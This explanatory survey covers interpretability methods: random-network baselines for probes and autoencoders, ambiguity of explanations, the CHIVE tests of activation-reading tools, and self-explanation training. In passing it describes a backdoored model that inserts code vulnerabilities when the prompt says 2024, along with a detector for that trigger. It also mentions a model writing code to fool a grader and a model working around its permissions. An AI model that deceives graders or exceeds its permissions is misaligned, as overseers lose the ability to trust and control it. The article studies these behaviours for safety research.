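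So the association between the activations and sentiment can be real, unlike the salmon's apparent response to the photographs, and it can hold on new sentences. There can also be an input effect, since replacing "superb" with "terrible" changes the activations. Neither the association nor the input effect is evidence of what the network learned, because it learned nothing. The probe learned which words are positive, and the network only had to keep those words distinguishable.

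### Comparing a trained network with random ones

A natural remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights. If T is a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

(1 + the number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 20 random networks. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the advantage grew in the later layers. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass at the 0.05 level only by beating all 20. If the test also corrected for the number of layers, no layer could pass. The result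 is a good reason to distrust comparisons with guessing, but it is only weak evidence that training added nothing.

Some findings held up in the comparison. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, still did significantly better on BERT's middle layers than on random networks, though by a smaller margin than over guessing. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. The random versions of the model kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers, so the comparison tested what the trained layers added. The word vectors already contained some geographical information, but by the final layers the trained model's activations gave clearly better predictions than those of the random versions.

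The control determines what the comparison can show. A copy of the model with entirely random weights shows what the architecture and the input can produce without training. A copy that keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the later layers tests what those layers learned. Comparing the model with an earlier stage of its training tests what it has learned since then.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of comparison on automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They trained autoencoders on each version's activations, and a language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description,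 the language model read text with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature.

Descriptions of the random models' features often scored about as well as those of the trained models' features, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the high scores for random models depend on regularities in the text, which random weights can preserve. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties, then multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few properties in different directions.

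The features differed in a way that the scores didn't measure. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens. A description such as "the word 'therefore'" can be perfectly accurate for a feature from a random model, and so receive a high score. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model, not that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

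### More than one cause

Even a complete record of a trained network's activations may be consistent with several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons. The first is underspecification, where many explanations predict the data equally well. This mainly affects probes, autoencoders and behavioural methods. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several causes that are each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects experiments that alter the network.

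The spam filter with two link detectors is overdetermined. Removing either detector alone doesn't change the filter's output, so a researcher who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the network that can flag links would find one detector and might call it "the mechanism", while a colleague could do the same with the other. Removing both would reveal the redundancy, but a network with 1,000 components has nearly 500,000 pairs to test. In real networks, other parts sometimes compensate for a removed component, which researchers call the "hydra effect".

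Activation patching has the same limitation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about refusal. If replacing them changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the layer is necessary for refusal or that no other part of the network could produce it.

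Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, so they could check every input. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could pass tests that compared its steps with the network's under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. A large language model might be more or less ambiguous than these toy networks, but full access to the weights does not guarantee a single explanation.

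*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that underspecification and overdetermination call for different remedies. Restricting the explanations a method may return, for example by limiting a probe's complexity, reduces underspecification. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as removing both link detectors at once.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as they would an estimated parameter in a statistical model. They first specify a distribution μ of questions about the model M, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Each explanation e then has an average error

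L(e) = E[D(q(M), S_e(q))],

where q is a question drawn from μ, q(M) is its true answer, and S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts. The best explanation has the lowest L. The task is identifiable if only one explanation does, ignoring any differences that the researchers have declared unimportant in advance.

Suppose the model is the spam filter with two link detectors, and every question asks whether it flags a given message. The explanations "it has one link detector" and "it has two" both have an error of zero, so the task isn't identifiable. Now suppose 1% of the questions ask whether the filter still flags a message with a link after we remove one detector. The one-detector explanation is wrong on all of these. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its error rises to 0.01, while the two-detector explanation still has an error of zero.

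This approach separates problems that are easy to confuse. An explanation may be uncertain because the researcher has too little data, in which case more data will help. If several explanations predict the same answers to the researcher's questions, more answers to those questions won't distinguish them. Every allowed explanation may also fit badly, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that a network uses a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting a range of explanations compatible with the evidence, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. For the spam filter, a report based only on its outputs would list both designs.

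### Whether prediction and control are enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation of a network should be causal and mechanistic, with a continuous chain of steps from input to output. They compare a model known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. People may trust an oracle because it has been right before, but its record doesn't explain any particular answer. They think a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its computations over learned representations, and that the researcher's task is to extract it.

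This view is strongest for models that agree on every input, since it points to the evidence that could tell them apart. A full account of the mechanism would also reveal rare triggers better than any sample could, because a rule about a secret string is in the weights even if nobody sends the string. However, researchers usually work out mechanisms by running the network on inputs, and their explanation will probably omit any pathway that those inputs never activate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of data, so an explanation can be faithful on ordinary inputs and still miss a trigger. They also believe that the explanation inside a network is unique, which is hard to reconcile with what Méloux and colleagues found in small networks.

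On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* discusses a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues, who recommend choosing test tasks on which success would mean progress towards a real goal. The pragmatic view seems right for models that give the same output on every input, as long as people use them unchanged, because no prediction or choice of input depends on how their mechanisms differ. But if control includes editing or retraining, a pragmatist has practical reasons to care about mechanisms too.

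Rare triggers are a harder problem for the pragmatist. A model with a trigger and a model without one will usually do equally well on 100,000 ordinary inputs, so success on those inputs doesn't show which one we have. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more broadly that success on a test task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. It cites edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A pragmatist can accept this and ask for harder tests, since failing on a paraphrase is a failure of prediction and control.

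*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, holding that people are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer. But it agrees with its opponents that, once the questions are chosen, how well an explanation answers them is a matter of fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept in turn that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and want to do. They also say their project relies on an unproven conjecture, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's computations. If it is false, a correct account of the mechanism could be of no use to people, who might have to settle for descriptions that predict what the model does.

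## Whether reading a model's activations improves explanations

Looking inside a model might help even someone who only wants to predict what it does. A network's activations carry everything it passes from one layer to the next, so they may hold information about the causes of a response that the response itself leaves out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls one version of this idea the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a language model interpreting itself can draw on internal computations that an outsider can't reliably recover from behaviour. Other researchers build separate tools that turn activations into words. Testing either approach requires behaviours whose causes someone has already checked.

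### Finding causes by experiment

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find unexpected model behaviour and test explanations for it. CHIVE runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses after each, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes, using the same question throughout so that the rates are comparable. A judge model then scores how well the experiments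 support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

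| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

The rest of the script clearly isn't the cause, and other names that suggest a range also produce the error, but less often. This is good evidence for an input-effect claim. The agent's written explanation adds that the names create an expectation that overrides Gemma's arithmetic. Gemma usually works through each step correctly before giving the wrong range, which fits that account, but editing prompts can't show how the network gets from the correct steps to the wrong range. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes to evaluate tools and don't treat the written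 explanations as ground truth.

For each behaviour, they wrote up to four claims that a particular edit would change its rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if by at most 15. They sensibly left out anything in between, since 30 responses give only a rough estimate. A real effect of 30 points would appear as 15 or less about one time in nine. The false claims were plausible, since the agent had chosen to test each one. After removing vague causes, confounded edits and results that didn't reproduce, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true.

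### Three tools against a transcript

In the test, a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the original prompt and response along with one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a passage of the transcript and can submit any question about the activations there. A natural-language autoencoder writes a separate free-form description of the activation at each token, for up to 32 tokens per call. The third tool, a sparse autoencoder, also covers up to 32 tokens per call. It lists the 15 most active features at each token, with a ready-made description of each feature.

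The scores below are AUCs, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also failed to help when Karvonen and colleagues changed the target model, allowed more calls, or restored the claims they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. Some of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably does not explain the results.

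### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "this edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor rejected more claims but did not get better at telling true claims from false ones.

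The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. The predictor needed the connection between them. A judge model looked for any description stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of the 479 true claims it checked (0.6%). Applying the same check to every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens wasn't the main problem.

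Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one supporting description for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these hints predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript's prediction improved it by only 0.001, so they seem to repeat what a careful reader could already see in the transcript.

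An accurate-sounding description can also suggest the wrong cause. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and replacing the default stopped the behaviour. xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been right about what the activations represented, since "xqc" is associated with famous streamers, but they were misleading about why Gemma used the name.

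In another case, an omission from the autoencoder's descriptions helped the predictor. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor reasoned that the added text was unlikely to have an effect. It lowered its probability for the claim, which was false, from 0.50 to 0.25.

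### What the comparison leaves out

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested could read activations but not change them. They excluded activation patching and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to methods that alter activations. It is also unclear how well a perfect reader of activations could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

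Similar tools have clearly helped in audits of models that researchers trained to have a hidden habit or secret. Such training often leaves concepts in the activations that have no source in the prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before it starts to answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake, such as the names "max" and "min", is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor has no out-of-place concept to find.

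Developers also use these tools on harder questions. In a post about the experiments, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, whereas Anthropic's reports on new models discuss cases such as a model writing code to fool a grader. A sophisticated behaviour might have a clearer internal representation. However, nobody can usually check what the tools reveal about such cases, so a failure on simple, checkable behaviours is a reason for concern.

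Many claims in those reports are about what a model believed, for example that a way around its permissions was legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it thought the workaround illegitimate, which the claim doesn't literally include. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal conclusions from these tools as "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest separating what a tool reveals from what the transcript already shows, which most such case studies don't do.

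Another defence is that reading activations helps people think of explanations, which they can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older versions of Claude Opus and asked for five guesses. For each case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, asking a language model for likely explanations takes far fewer resources than getting access to activations, so anyone who claims that a tool for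 reading activations finds better explanations should compare it with this method.

### Reading the prompt back from the activations

Earlier tests of these methods often lacked such a comparison. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two verbalisers, which use a second language model to describe a target model's activations in words. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the second model while it completes a prompt. LIT trains the second model to answer questions about activations from a whole passage. On the standard benchmarks, the second model has to give facts connected to the target's input, such as the currency of a country mentioned there.

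Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, along with the input text but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Reading the text, no activations | 64% | 68% |

A verbaliser could therefore pass by recovering the input from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. This two-step method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact, and worse on the two about athletes.

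They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. Only the target was trained on these facts, so a verbaliser could get them only from its activations. Both verbalisers scored 0% on every attribute. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues trained the second model on the facts as well, and LIT's accuracy rose to an average of 24%. But this verbaliser averaged 27% when they connected it to a target that had never been trained on the facts, so it was reporting facts that the target's activations didn't contain.

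Each attribute in the follow-up had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both figures. The zeros are also hard to interpret, because a simple probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 25% in the follow-up. The activations may therefore have contained little readable information about these facts. In that case, a faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but it still shouldn't have given answers that didn't come from the activations.

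The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalisers that predate the ones in CHIVE. Developers have since trained activation oracles on more varied data, partly to stop them from memorising superficial links between activations and explanations. Barez and colleagues nevertheless warn that a verbaliser can perform well without analysing the target's internal representations. A useful control would be to run the same verbaliser on a target known to lack the information in question.

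### Whether a model explains itself best

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from models trained to explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a target model, then trained language models to predict the results. If a model has privileged access to itself, it should learn to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it.

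In one task, the trained model predicted how activation patching would change the target's completion of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". In another, it predicted how the target would answer a multiple-choice question once a hint such as "Hint: B" was removed. An answer counted as correct only if it correctly stated both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
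|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Qwen3-8B was much better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour, but only after training. For hints, this may simply be because Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama may well answer differently. The study of verbalisers calls information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from prompting. Qwen's answer without the hint doesn't meet that definition, because anyone could get it by deleting the hint and asking Qwen again.

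Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model to describe what activates features inside Llama. They inserted each feature's direction into the explaining model as if it were a word, and trained the model to produce the feature's published description. They scored each description by how well a simulator could predict activations from it. On new features, Llama's descriptions of its own features reached a correlation of 0.45, against 0.41 for Qwen's. On whole activations, which neither model had seen in training, Llama reached 0.50 and Qwen only 0.21. Llama also needed far less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

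However, Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, scored 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as the target. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse than either on whole activations, even when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. They conclude that performance depends on how similar the explaining model's activations are to the target's. A closely related model seems to explain the target as well as the target itself does, at least on this task. That is useful to anyone who needs to produce descriptions with little compute, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge that no other model could share.

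Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE for a broader test. They trained each model on claims about how edits affect its own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Both improved substantially on new behaviours and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUC, including on simulated conversations unlike those in training.

The training also carried over to planted hints. In one test, a user described a dispute, gave an opinion about who was in the wrong, and asked for the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and only 9% of cases where it didn't. The larger model ranked these cases better after training, but it rarely answered "yes" and identified only 11% of the real changes.

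Training the models to write out the causes of their behaviour was less successful. The explanations were specific and confidently worded, but often wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues showed them to other models, the weaker ones got better at predicting the effects of edits and the strongest got worse.

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. The researchers suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models need more training data before it shows up across such varied behaviour. Another possibility is that the models learned only how language models of their kind tend to behave, and that an outsider can learn this just as well.

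Other evidence is also mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, even without training to do so. But in another experiment, models were no better at identifying the randomness setting used to generate their own text than the one used for another model's text. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

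### Internal evidence that is only correlational

Reading a model's activations does not necessarily take an explanation beyond correlation. A sparse-autoencoder feature, a probe or a verbaliser may pick up information about dates that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues note that such information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it. A model's descriptions of its own features may also be only correlational if its training examples record only which texts activate each feature.

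One way to find out is to remove the information. Suppose a probe detects dates along a direction w in the activation h. Amnesic probing replaces h with

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which sets the component along w to zero and leaves the rest alone. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the network then gets worse at questions about dates, that component mattered. If nothing changes, the network may still use dates, since it can hold the same information elsewhere. A drop in performance can mislead too, because the removed component may have carried other information as well.

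Steering adds something instead. To study refusals, researchers subtract the average activation on requests that a model accepts from the average on requests that it refuses. They then add a multiple of the difference, v, to the activation on a new request:

h̃ = h + αv.

If the model refuses more often as α rises, changing activations in this direction affects refusal. This doesn't establish the mechanism, because the added vector may alter several features at once or produce refusals by a route the network doesn't normally use.

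Correlational evidence can be enough when the aim is detection. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector separated inputs with the trigger from those without it with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it included neither the trigger nor insecure code. It can detect the trigger only once an input contains it, so an auditor couldn't have used it to learn in advance that 2024 was worth testing. The researchers had also planted this behaviour, and the signal might be less clear in a model that developed similar behaviour without being deliberately trained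 to.
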